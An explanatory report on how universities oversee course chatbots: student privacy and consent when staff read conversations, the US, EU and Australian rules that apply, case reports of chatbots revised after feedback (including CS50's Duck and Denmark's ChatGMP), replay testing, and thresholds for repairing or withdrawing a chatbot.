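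Students who hesitate to ask questions may have the most to lose when teachers read chatbot conversations. At KAIST, Kweon and colleagues found that students who had held back questions from human instructors used the assistant more than others did. If they use it because nobody will think their questions are silly, they may stop when they learn that a teacher is reading.

### What students say they would accept

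Researchers have mostly asked students about monitoring rather than measured how it changes their behaviour. Ma and colleagues designed their dashboard partly to avoid discouraging questions, but they acknowledge that they did not observe whether this worked.

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a programming experiment, gives some indirect evidence on whether monitoring drives students to other chatbots. Of its 132 students, 20 used another chatbot as well as the one provided. The researchers sorted these students' reasons into three categories: inadequate guidance (17), going in circles (4) and forgetting context (2). None concerned being watched. However, students who dislike being recorded are less likely to join a study, and the experiment did not compare monitored and unmonitored versions.

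Worry about teachers' judgement seems to make students more secretive. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) reports that students who worried more about this judgement were less willing to disclose their use of AI. Some feared that disclosure would let the university monitor how they learn. The study measured students' willingness to disclose their use rather than whether they actually disclosed it.

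Students' views also depend on who would see the data and why. In *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?*, Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein (2026) asked 926 students at the University of Zurich about an imagined AI study companion.

| Who could have access to the data | Students in favour |
|---|---|
| The student | 91.4% |
| The team developing the companion | 69.3% |
| Researchers, for academic purposes | 57.1% |
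| University officials, for administration | 38.7% |
| University officials, for assessment | 23.2% |
| External companies | 5.0% |

In an April 2024 survey, more than twice as many students accepted access for research as for assessment. The survey covered about 3% of the university's students, and its published results don't address transcripts or access by a student's own teacher, so they are only a rough guide to what students would accept with a real course chatbot.

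Students' willingness to share also depends on the type of data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 Chinese secondary school pupils about AI tutors for mathematics. About 75% would share their problem-solving steps and 73% their common mistakes, but only 35% would share whether they were paying attention. University students may feel differently, but the eight students who tried the dashboard built by Ma and colleagues made a similar distinction. They were generally comfortable with teachers seeing a summary of what students found difficult. One did not want to share how many questions they had asked, and another wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to stay private. A third warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would make students less willing to use AI tools. These eight students were looking at other people's conversations,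 which probably made them more comfortable.

People may trust a university's own chatbot more than a commercial one. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 116 students and staff at a German university who regularly used both its chatbot and ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, their privacy concerns averaged 2.38 for the campus chatbot and 3.61 for ChatGPT. The university did have stronger safeguards, such as keeping conversations out of model training. But 14.7% of these users answered none of five factual questions about the campus system correctly, so some of the trust may come from the university's logo. This is a problem if staff read the conversations, because students may write most freely in the chatbot that their own university can see. A notice that staff may read conversations should therefore appear in the chat window, not only in a privacy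 policy.

A university could measure the effect of monitoring by randomly assigning course sections different rules and telling students truthfully which apply. In some sections, staff would read a random sample of conversations with names removed. In others, the teacher could read conversations with names attached. The university would then compare how many questions students asked and how many were basic. It would also need an anonymous survey about students' use of other chatbots.

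### Consent designs and their cost

Students in a modern physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington could decline to take part in research without losing the chatbot's help. Dange and Lopez report that 47 of about 62 students signed a consent form. The rest could use an identical chatbot, and the researchers did not log or analyse their messages.

A department copying this design should decide who asks for consent. Lopez taught the physics course, and students may find it hard to refuse someone who marks their exams. A colleague can collect the forms and keep the names from the teacher until grades are final. The form should also explain what data the supplier keeps. The physics bot ran on an OpenAI model, so even messages the researchers did not log passed through OpenAI's systems.

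Staff therefore know nothing about how the chatbot served the quarter of the class who did not consent. Suppose 20% of the 47 consenting students asked for full solutions, but 50% of the other 15 did. The log would show 20%, while the true figure for the class would be 27%. Students who mainly want answers have an obvious reason to refuse consent, so the log could easily understate how many students ask for full solutions.

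Some studies lose many more students:

| Course | Enrolled | In the analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programming, KAIST | 477 | 472 | 99% |
| Introductory programming, Australasia | 1,034 | 885 | 86% |
| Modern physics, Texas | about 62 | 47 | 76% |
| Artificial intelligence, Massachusetts | 295 | 203 | 69% |
| Data science, London School of Economics (LSE) | 103 | 47 | 46% |
| Cybersecurity, Arizona | 720 | 309 | 43% |

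In the LSE course described in *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026), 83 students consented but only 47 shared at least one log. The gap may not reflect refusal alone, since some of the other 36 may never have used the tutor. Asking students to send their own logs lets them hold back a conversation they regret, but it produces a more selective sample than collecting logs automatically after consent.

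The Australasian study, *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), had ethics approval to analyse coursework data that students produce anyway. It used a graded lab exercise, which helps explain the high share. Analysing coursework data gives a fuller picture of the class, but it makes the university more responsible for protecting students who might have refused if asked individually.

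Another option is to let students opt out of the tool. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (2025) quotes LSE guidance suggesting that teachers offer this choice to students concerned about privacy, cost or security. The Texas design is better for students who want help but don't want to be recorded. Whichever design it uses, a department should report how many students are missing from the data and, as the Arizona researchers did, compare participants' results with those of the whole class.

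### Names, readers and retention

An *anonymous link* lets students open the chatbot without logging in, so the log holds no account names. This suits a department that only wants to check the bot's answers. But staff cannot track a student's use over the term, compare conversations with marks, find and delete one student's messages, or contact a student who seems to be in danger.

Replacing each name with a random code solves most of these problems if someone outside the course holds the list linking codes to names. That person can match conversations with marks, remove the codes and give the researchers only the combined data.

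Students also identify themselves in what they write. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 American undergraduates uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories to a secure server, and the team removed identifying details before any researcher read them. The study collected no information on the students' backgrounds or degree subjects. This protects the students, but a university with similarly limited data could not check whether a chatbot treats groups differently.

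Some universities leave it to students to remove personal details. McGill, for example, advises them to do so before writing to a chatbot. The advice is sensible, but an upset or hurried student is likely to forget it, so software should remove any remaining personal details before storing the conversation.

Few teachers need to read every conversation. Teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted alerts and summaries, with the option to open a conversation when something looked wrong. According to Ghai's *Watching Students Think* (2026), Nectir, which sells course assistants, shows teachers the themes a class asks about but not individual chats. Teachers can still require students to submit a conversation with an assignment, so the privacy of these chats depends partly on the teacher.

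A dashboard can reveal private information about students even if it hides their transcripts. For example, the prototype by Ma and colleagues lists students by name, so a teacher can see whose conversations it flagged. For routine checks, it would be better to show themes for the whole class and leave out any that fewer than about five students raised. Staff who need a named transcript should give a reason, and the system should record who opened it.

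How long a university keeps each kind of record, its *retention period*, should depend on what the record is for. A department might delete ordinary transcripts after the deadline for grade appeals and keep only counts to compare with later years. An anchor set for checking an LLM judge has to be kept longer, so the department should ask permission from the students whose conversations it would include, or write artificial conversations instead.

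### Quality assurance or research

A teacher who reads 20 conversations to improve next week's system prompt is doing quality assurance, but a teacher who analyses the same conversations to publish a finding about how students learn is doing research. American federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An ethics board normally has to approve research on people or confirm that it is exempt. Studies of ordinary teaching methods are often exempt.

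A project's purpose determines which rules apply, so calling it quality assurance does not avoid ethics review. Rules also differ between countries and institutions. The Zurich survey needed no formal approval under the university's regulations, though the researchers still obtained students' consent. A department that may want to publish should ask the ethics board before term starts, because it is much harder to contact students and get their consent afterwards. Privacy law applies to both research and quality assurance.

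### American student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers universities that receive federal education funding. It protects *education records*, which are records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the university or someone acting for it. A conversation stored under a student's name very probably qualifies, but one in a student's private ChatGPT account does not unless the university obtains a copy.

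FERPA limits who may see records much more than it limits what a university may record. Staff can read a conversation without the student's consent if they have a "legitimate educational interest", which the university must define in a yearly notice. A teacher who is improving a course would normally have such an interest in its conversations, but a colleague who is only curious would not. The university must take reasonable steps to prevent staff without such an interest from reading them.

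A chatbot company can receive student records without students' consent if it does work that university employees would otherwise do. The university must directly control how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company can't use them for its own unrelated purposes. Outside researchers generally need written consent or data from which nobody could reasonably identify a student. Studies done for the university to improve teaching are exempt from the consent requirement, but they require a written agreement, and the data must eventually be destroyed.

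FERPA gives students the right to see their own records within 45 days of asking. Staff should assume this includes any label attached to a student's conversations, such as "relies on direct answers". FERPA sets no general deletion date, so a university that follows only this law could keep transcripts for decades.

### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter because it also covers collection and storage. A university needs a *lawful basis*, one of six permitted grounds, for each purpose. Consent is one of these grounds, but it must be freely given. Under the regulation, this is unlikely when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. A student who must accept monitoring to use a required tutor has not consented freely.

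Public universities can often rely on their public task of teaching instead of consent, if national law provides for it. Private ones may be able to rely on a legitimate interest that students' rights do not outweigh. In both cases, students can object, and the university must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Consent to take part in a study is separate from the lawful basis for handling the data, so an ethics board may require it even when that basis is the public task.

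Conversations can reveal a student's health, religion or sexuality, and the GDPR requires a further justification for handling such information. The university must also tell students what it collects and why, and keep personal data no longer than the purpose requires. If the university replaces names with codes but can still match the codes to students, the GDPR still applies.

When data use is likely to put people at high risk, the university must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before the use begins. In it, the university describes the planned use, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. European regulators list nine warning signs in their guidance and suggest that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A campus chatbot with an LLM judge could easily show four: systematic monitoring, scoring of people, sensitive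 data and large scale. The university must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when distress screening is added.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses in education has four entries:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
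- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

A tutoring bot that only answers questions about a course is not on this list, but small changes can put it there, and so can the software used to monitor it.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answers questions from course notes | No |
| Writes practice questions without scoring the answers | Probably not |
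| Scores answers and uses the results to choose what a student studies next | Probably |
| Marks coursework | Yes, in most cases |
| LLM judge that counts the chatbot's faults | No |
| LLM judge that rates each student's understanding | Probably |

Listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they *profile* people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate people automatically. A university that turns a general chatbot into a marking tool may also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it.

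A university that uses a high-risk system is a *deployer*. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the system appears to present a risk, the university must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and tell students when such a system helps make decisions about them. Public universities must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

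Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs record the events needed to trace how the system worked, so deployers do not necessarily have to keep every conversation in full. The six-month minimum does not apply to a plain tutoring bot.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for the listed uses, including those in education, is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Most other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty on providers to make sure people know they are talking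 to an AI system.

### Ongoing review in Australia

Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency holds universities to national standards that require a full review of every accredited course at least every seven years. Between reviews, universities must regularly monitor the quality of teaching, students' progress and how each unit is delivered. They must also let students give feedback, and must use that feedback to make improvements.

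The standards date from 2021 and do not mention chatbots, but a chatbot tutor that does part of a unit's teaching reasonably belongs in such a review. The standards don't require anyone to read every conversation. Unaided test results, student surveys and a small sample of transcripts could provide most of the evidence a review needs.

### Oversight or surveillance

In *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026), similar shares of staff (43% of 61) and students (46% of 37) chose the strongest level of concern about privacy and data ownership.

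Supporters of monitoring argue that a university would not let a new teaching assistant work for a year without anyone observing a class. A chatbot can give the same wrong explanation to hundreds of students, who may not notice the mistake. Reading conversations also improves teaching. One professor interviewed by Li and colleagues used them to "see where people are getting tripped up". *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) proposes a platform that shows teachers every student's queries and can block other AI tools. Blocking might work in a supervised room, but students at home can use those tools on their phones.

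Critics reply that study conversations are closer to rough notes than to work handed in. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) argues that students will take fewer intellectual risks if they know everything they write may be stored and analysed, although people learn partly by making mistakes. A teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* thought that parents might object to teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times". University students are adults and have at least as strong a claim as schoolchildren to study unobserved.

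A university can meet most of its responsibility for a chatbot by having someone outside the course read a random sample of conversations without names. The case for oversight is strongest when staff are checking the chatbot itself, and for that they need its replies and enough of each student's messages to understand them, but seldom the student's name. Having an outsider read unnamed conversations also avoids the situation where the objection to surveillance is strongest, in which a teacher routinely reads named conversations and also grades the students.

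Some reasons for reading conversations still conflict with keeping students anonymous. Staff can't help a student in danger without finding out who it is, and they can't tell whether a way of using the chatbot leads to better marks without linking students' conversations to their marks. Each of these purposes needs its own rule about who may identify a student and when. Staff who are allowed to identify a student in danger should not use that permission to look for cheating.

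## Case reports of chatbots revised after feedback

Universities that survey students and read their chatbot conversations will usually find something to fix. They complete the feedback loop only when they also measure the effect of the fix. Five case reports show how far teams have got in this process.

| Deployment | What prompted the change | Who decided | What changed | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
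| ChatGMP, Technical University of Denmark | Student surveys, then a comparison with a teacher | Teachers and researchers on the course | Interface and speech, later the language model | New ratings and exam pass rates, from groups that chose their format |
| PeteChat, Purdue University | Logs and four expert sessions | Development team | Limits on homework help, course-specific set-up | No results yet |
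| Study chatbot, Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile | Sessions with students | Research team | Emails and texts, then a Telegram bot, then a web tutor | Usage and interviews, no test of learning |
| Unit chatbots, University of Bristol | Ratings of answers | Project team | Better guidance on assessments (planned) | Not yet |
| CS50 tutor, Harvard University | Logs and staff complaints | Course staff | New instructions and a retrained model, in tests | Staff preferences, no test of learning |

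### ChatGMP and the teacher it replaced

Master's students at the Technical University of Denmark can take a course on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making products such as medicines and food. In one exercise, a group spends 45 minutes auditing a fictional drug company. The students ask questions, request documents and then write a report on whether the company follows the rules. Teachers used to play the company, which took so much time that the course could accept only 120 students.

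In 2024, a chatbot called ChatGMP took over the role for some groups. For each question, software found the most similar one from past audits, and a small language model wrote a reply based on the teacher's answer to it (Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*). The team chose a small model because it was less likely to invent things.

Students rated the teacher or the chatbot from 1 to 5 on four occasions:

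| Occasion | Answer quality, teacher | Answer quality, chatbot | Would recommend, teacher | Would recommend, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, groups chose | 3.79 | 3.54 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Spring 2025, groups chose | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.92 | 4.22 |
| Autumn 2025, everyone tried both | 4.33 | 2.33 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Spring 2026, groups chose | 4.16 | 4.00 | 4.72 | 4.85 |

In the spring 2025 survey, students complained that the bot did not recognise "document" and "procedure" as similar words, lost track of the conversation and repeated itself. They also wanted to paste in questions they had prepared, and some suggested adding speech. The team redesigned the interface, added speech input and output, and allowed pasting, but kept the same language model, so the more serious faults remained. In the autumn, students mostly typed and did not find the speech functions useful.

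The autumn test was a *crossover*, in which the same people try both options. Two groups of three students spent 45 minutes auditing the teacher and 45 minutes auditing the chatbot. Four of the six students preferred the teacher, two thought both were good, and nobody preferred the chatbot.

In the spring, each group chose to meet either the teacher or the chatbot. Many who picked the chatbot were curious about it or expected less stress, so they were probably inclined to like it. They also had no teacher's audit to compare it with. The autumn students had one, and one student called most of the bot's responses "generic and not suitable as primary evidence".

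The students' experience could also explain the lower ratings. The autumn students worked half-time in companies and had carried out real audits, while the spring students were new to the subject. The autumn crossover also had only six students, and the researchers' significance tests treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from 12 different people. With six students, a simple test for paired ratings would reach significance only if all six students' ratings differed in the same direction. The crossover gives good reason to doubt that the spring ratings showed how the bot compared with a teacher, but it can't show how large the gap was for beginners.

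The team then replaced the language model. Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar-Based Conversational AI Assistants in Engineering Education*, report that the 270 students accepted onto the course in spring 2026 formed 55 groups, of which 27 audited a teacher, 12 the chatbot and 16 a new talking avatar. The chatbot's ratings were its best so far, and the avatar's answers scored lower, at 3.50. But the groups had again chosen their format. The researchers acknowledge that random assignment would have been more rigorous, but say they put students' preferences first. Repeating the crossover with beginners would have been a much better test of the new model.

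Some of the earlier problems remained. Among student respondents, 69% of those who used the chatbot had to repeat questions to get what they wanted, compared with 40% of those who audited a teacher. Poor speech recognition may explain part of this.

The survey also revealed a fault that satisfaction ratings would not have shown. Teachers playing the company sometimes gave misleading answers on purpose so that students would learn to press for evidence. About a quarter of the students who audited a teacher said the answers were misleading, but none of those who audited the chatbot or avatar did, so the bot versions left out part of the exercise.

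On the final exam, 84.9% of the 53 chatbot students passed, compared with 93.0% of those who had audited a teacher. Caccavale and colleagues found no significant difference and describe the formats as equally effective at a high level. The data don't establish equal effectiveness, because they are compatible with a pass rate for chatbot students from nearly 19 points lower to about 3 points higher. The exam was also a multiple-choice test of general GMP rules, so it provides little evidence of whether students had learned to audit a company.

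### PeteChat's new limits

The PeteChat team at Purdue began with chat logs from an undergraduate Python course in autumn 2025, before the bot had any special limits on homework help. *Tutor, Not Solver* analyses 142 student messages and 142 replies from these logs. In 7% of messages, students asked directly for a solution, and in 13% they tested what the bot would do (22% when they were debugging homework). The bot gave away a solution in six replies (about 4%). Nearly 30% of its replies were generic, two contained outdated or wrong course information, and no student visibly built on a hint.

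The team also held sessions with two teaching assistants, an interface designer and one of the bot's own developers. It then made several changes:

- Instructors mark which assignments are active. If a question resembles one of them, PeteChat refuses to give the full solution and offers hints.
- Answers about deadlines show when the source was last updated and tell students to check the official page.
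- The opening screen suggests questions that fit the course.
- Instructors can upload documents and set the bot's tone.

More Python courses began using the redesigned version in spring 2026, but the team has not yet reported results. It will need far more data to judge the new limits. If the limits cut the share of replies that give away a solution from 4% to 2%, detecting the change reliably would take about 1,100 replies from each version.

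The limits also may not stop students from relying on ChatGPT, which was the teaching assistants' biggest worry. A stricter PeteChat could even lead more students to use ChatGPT. Besides counting refusals, the team should therefore ask students which other tools they use and look at exam results.

### Three versions in Chile

Checking usage is reasonable when a team's main problem is that students ignore the tool. *A GAI-Based Chatbot for Scaffolding Self-Regulated Learning* (Hilliger, Pérez-Sanagustín and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of work on a tool to help students plan, carry out and reflect on their studies.

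In 2022, the team emailed or texted planning advice to students at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and a public university. In group sessions, 16 students sorted cards showing different messages by clarity and usefulness. They found plain text hard to act on and wanted advice that fitted their own course.

The team responded in 2023 with a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, which had information about one course's readings and test dates. Use fell after the first few weeks. Students said that few of them used Telegram, and that an extra app for one course was not worth installing. The bot also had little information about the course's content.

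For 2024, the team built a website for the bot so that students needed no app, gave it the course readings and instructed it to guide students with questions. Of 34 students, 15 tried it. Eight of those kept using it, sending about 24 messages each on average, and the other seven sent one or two. Students mainly used it to get answers about the readings, which was not quite the use the team had intended.

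The last round of interviews, in 2024, was less informative than the 2023 round. In 2023, the researchers asked students why they did not use the bot and learned about the trouble with Telegram. In 2024, they interviewed five of the eight regular users but did not ask the 19 students who never opened the website why they hadn't.

Hilliger and colleagues conclude that chatbots can support students' planning and reflection if teachers build them into the course. Students valued the bot's knowledge of their readings, which gives some support for the importance of building it into the course. But the researchers did not measure whether students planned or reflected better, and say they did not aim to demonstrate such effects.

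### Bristol's weakest answers

At the University of Bristol, about 750 students on three business and economics units could use chatbots that answered from approved teaching materials. Kremantzis, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined a survey, focus groups and records of 430 anonymous sessions. About 60% of the sessions took place outside weekday working hours, when staff were less likely to be available.

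Students' ratings of individual answers were 67.5% positive overall, but this ranged from 81.3% for deadlines to 48.8% for *summative assessment*, the work that counts towards a final mark. Students also asked about assessment more than any other subject, in 43% of the typed questions that the team categorised. The published report does not give the number of ratings behind each percentage, so the exact gap is uncertain.

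The team decided to repair these answers before offering the chatbots more widely. It plans to write a card for each unit with the task, weighting, deadline, marking criteria and links to official sources. It also wants to make sure the software passes on each question's unit and topic, offer students another route after a bad answer, and send high-risk questions to staff. Once the cards are in place, the team can ask for the same ratings again and see whether the 48.8% figure has changed.

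### CS50 and the long system prompt

Harvard's CS50 introduced its AI tutor, the CS50 Duck, in 2023. By November 2024, about 211,000 students had used it, most of them online. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving AI in CS50*, report that the system prompt had grown to nearly 1,000 tokens (perhaps 750 words). As the instructions became more detailed, the tutor followed them less reliably, a problem the team calls "instruction dilution".

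The tutor's prompt prohibited it from giving students code that solved their problems, yet 22% of its replies and 48% of conversations contained blocks of code. Not every block was a solution, and a short example can be good teaching. But the share of replies with code rose from 20% with GPT-4 to 25% after the course moved to GPT-4o, and the share of conversations with code rose from 44% to 56%.

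Staff had no systematic way to compare versions, so they developed one in summer 2024. They took 50 questions that students had asked over the previous year and generated replies with the existing prompt and with a new one that told the tutor to ask leading questions. 29 people who had taught on the course chose the better reply to each question. For requests to write code, they preferred the new prompt in 54% of comparisons and the old one in 41%. For debugging, they preferred the old prompt by 53% to 46%. Their comments suggested that the old version gave too much help and the new one sometimes gave too little.

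That autumn, 72 staff at Harvard and Yale held whole conversations with three versions of the tutor. One used the original prompt, another used the new prompt from the summer with four example conversations added, and the third was a model retrained on 50 examples. Staff preferred the two newer versions to the original about 60% of the time. This is useful evidence of what experienced teachers like, but nobody tested which version helped students learn.

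The tutor has stayed in use since then, and the autumn 2026 course page still links to it (CS50, 2026). In its list of changes for the 2025–26 high school version of the course, CS50 promises an "even-better" Duck but gives no measurements. In *Taming the Duck, for starters*, Larkin (2026) reports that David Malan, the course's longtime instructor, thinks the tutor is a net positive and improving.

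Comparing this year's marks with those of earlier years would be a poor way to judge the tutor, because changes to the course could also affect them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *‘Night and Day’* (2026), Henry Leitner has taken over while Malan is on sabbatical, and two shorter lectures a week have replaced one long one.

### Replay testing

The comparison of 50 saved questions is an example of *replay testing*. Staff put questions from past students to the current and planned versions of a chatbot, and compare the replies before students get the new version.

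Replay testing is especially important when a vendor changes the model, because the tutor can behave differently even if the department has not changed its prompt or course materials, as happened in CS50. Vendors also retire old models, sometimes before a department has compared them with the new ones, so staff should save the old version's replies along with the questions.

On 9 April 2026, a fault in the Mistral model behind ChatGMP forced the team to move three planned audits to the avatar. The team then added Google's Gemini as a backup, and students can now switch between the two models. A department that adds a backup model should test both by replaying its questions through each, and record which one students were using when they rated the bot.

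Fifty questions are enough to reveal large differences, but not a change as small as the one at CS50. If code appears in 20% of the old replies and 25% of the new ones, staff would expect to find it in 10 old replies and 12 or 13 new ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Software can count blocks of code, so staff could replay 2,000 questions for the count and read a smaller sample themselves.

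Suppose people read the replies of a chatbot's old and new versions to the same 200 questions. Both versions give away the answer to 6 questions, only the old one to 4 others, and only the new one to another 18. The share of answers given away has therefore risen from 5% to 12%. If the two versions were equally likely to give away answers, a split as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur less than 1% of the time, so staff should delay the update.

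As in a paired audit, the readers should not know which version wrote which reply, and staff should put some questions to each version more than once. The set should include questions that caused trouble in the past. Staff should also set some questions aside while they adjust the prompt, or they may end up with one that works well only on the questions they tested.

An LLM judge can compare more replies than people can. At CS50, a judge's choices matched human choices on 82% of 50 questions, although Liu and colleagues at Harvard seem to have counted a choice as a match if it agreed with any of three sets of human choices.

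Replay works best for first replies, because a student's second message responds to what the old version said and may make no sense after a different reply. The CS50 team tried generating student messages with software but found them too unrealistic, so its staff held the longer conversations themselves.

### The chatbots nobody writes about

The people who built or ran the chatbots wrote all five reports while their projects were still going. A team that gives up on a tool has little reason to publish. If universities launched 20 chatbots and withdrew ten, and teams wrote up six of the surviving chatbots but only one of the withdrawn ones, six of the seven reports would describe chatbots that lasted, although only half did.

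The Telegram bot in Chile came closest to a withdrawal among these cases. The team dropped that version after a year but continued the project. Switching to a better language model halfway through, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, did not prevent this, partly because students did not want the app. A report that covered only the website would have left out one of the study's most useful findings.

Chatbots can also fail before launch. In the trial by Li and colleagues, for example, an instructor gave up on an inaccurate bot. A department that withdraws a chatbot could help others by publishing one page on what it tried, how many students used it and why it stopped.

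### A procedure for one semester

The cases suggest a routine that one course could manage. The example below assumes 300 students, two sections and a 15-week semester.

| When | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Replay at least 100 saved questions, collect marks from earlier years and write down the thresholds |
| Week 1 | Give a short unaided test and ask students which AI tools they already use |
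| Every week | Read 30 random conversations with names removed |
| Week 6 | Give an unaided test on the first unit |
| Week 7 | Survey everyone on the class list, including students who don't use the chatbot |
| Week 12 | Give an unaided test on the second unit |
| Week 15 | Hold the decision meeting |

The *baseline*, the measurements taken before students start using the chatbot, is the easiest step to skip and the hardest to reconstruct later. If the course is using a chatbot for the first time, staff can write the test questions themselves or take them from emails and forum posts.

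Reading 30 conversations takes about an hour and a half. Someone outside the course should do it, and mark any wrong content in each conversation and any full solutions that the teacher's instructions forbid. If the course materials lack an answer, staff can add it that week, much as Northridge's staff do with their bot's store of answers.

The survey should ask about each kind of question separately, because Bristol's overall rating hid the weak answers on assessment.

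Measuring the chatbot's effect with the unaided tests requires some students to study without it, so one section has it for the first unit and the other has it for the second.

Repairing a chatbot during the semester makes the results harder to interpret. Staff should fix dangerous faults immediately, save smaller changes for the break between units, and record the date of each change. A course with enough students could instead randomly assign them to the old or new version, as EduWild did when testing its repair.

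The decision meeting needs the teacher, a student, someone from student support and at least one person who did not build or choose the chatbot. One named person should make the decision and write down the reasons.

### Thresholds for repairing, restricting or withdrawing

Without thresholds, staff can explain away almost any poor result. They can say that ratings are low because this year's students are demanding, or that exam marks are low because the exam was hard. Such explanations are sometimes right, but they are more convincing when staff have said in advance what result would count as a failure.

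The thresholds below are a starting point for the example course. They are based on judgement rather than research. A course where wrong answers could do serious harm, such as nursing, should set stricter ones.

| Measure | Repair | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content, in 120 conversations over four weeks | 6 or more | 12 or more: block the affected topics | 12 or more again after a repair |
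| Forbidden full solutions, in the same 120 | 6 or more | 12 or more: turn it off for graded work | 12 or more again after a repair |
| Positive ratings for one kind of question, from at least 50 ratings | Under 65% | Under 50%: give only links to official pages | Not on ratings alone |
| Unaided tests, with the chatbot minus without | Below 0 | −0.1 SD or lower: supervised sessions only | −0.2 SD or lower |
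| Harmful advice to a student at risk, or exposure of another student's data | – | – | One confirmed case: turn it off the same day |

If there had been enough ratings, Bristol's chatbots would, under these rules, have answered questions about summative assessment only with links until the new cards were ready. They could still have answered questions about deadlines.

A sample will sometimes reach a threshold by chance. If 3% of all conversations contain wrong content, a sample of 120 has about a 15% chance of including six or more such conversations. If the true rate is 8%, the chance is about 92%. An unnecessary repair takes a few hours, so a 15% error rate is tolerable for the first column. It would be too high for a decision to withdraw the chatbot, so the withdrawal column requires a second failure after a repair.

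The test results are also uncertain. If students' marks on the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated effect of the chatbot could be off by about 0.11 SD in either direction. For a chatbot with no effect, the estimate would be −0.1 SD or lower only about 4% of the time, but below zero half the time. A result just below zero therefore justifies looking at how the chatbot helps students, but not turning it off. Differences between the two sections, such as a lively class or a missed lecture, add to the uncertainty.

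If students like the chatbot but do worse on the unaided tests, the tests should count for more. If the tests show a gain but few students used the chatbot, staff should check whether the gain came from those students before crediting the chatbot. They can change a threshold that turns out to be unreasonable, but the new one should apply from the following semester.
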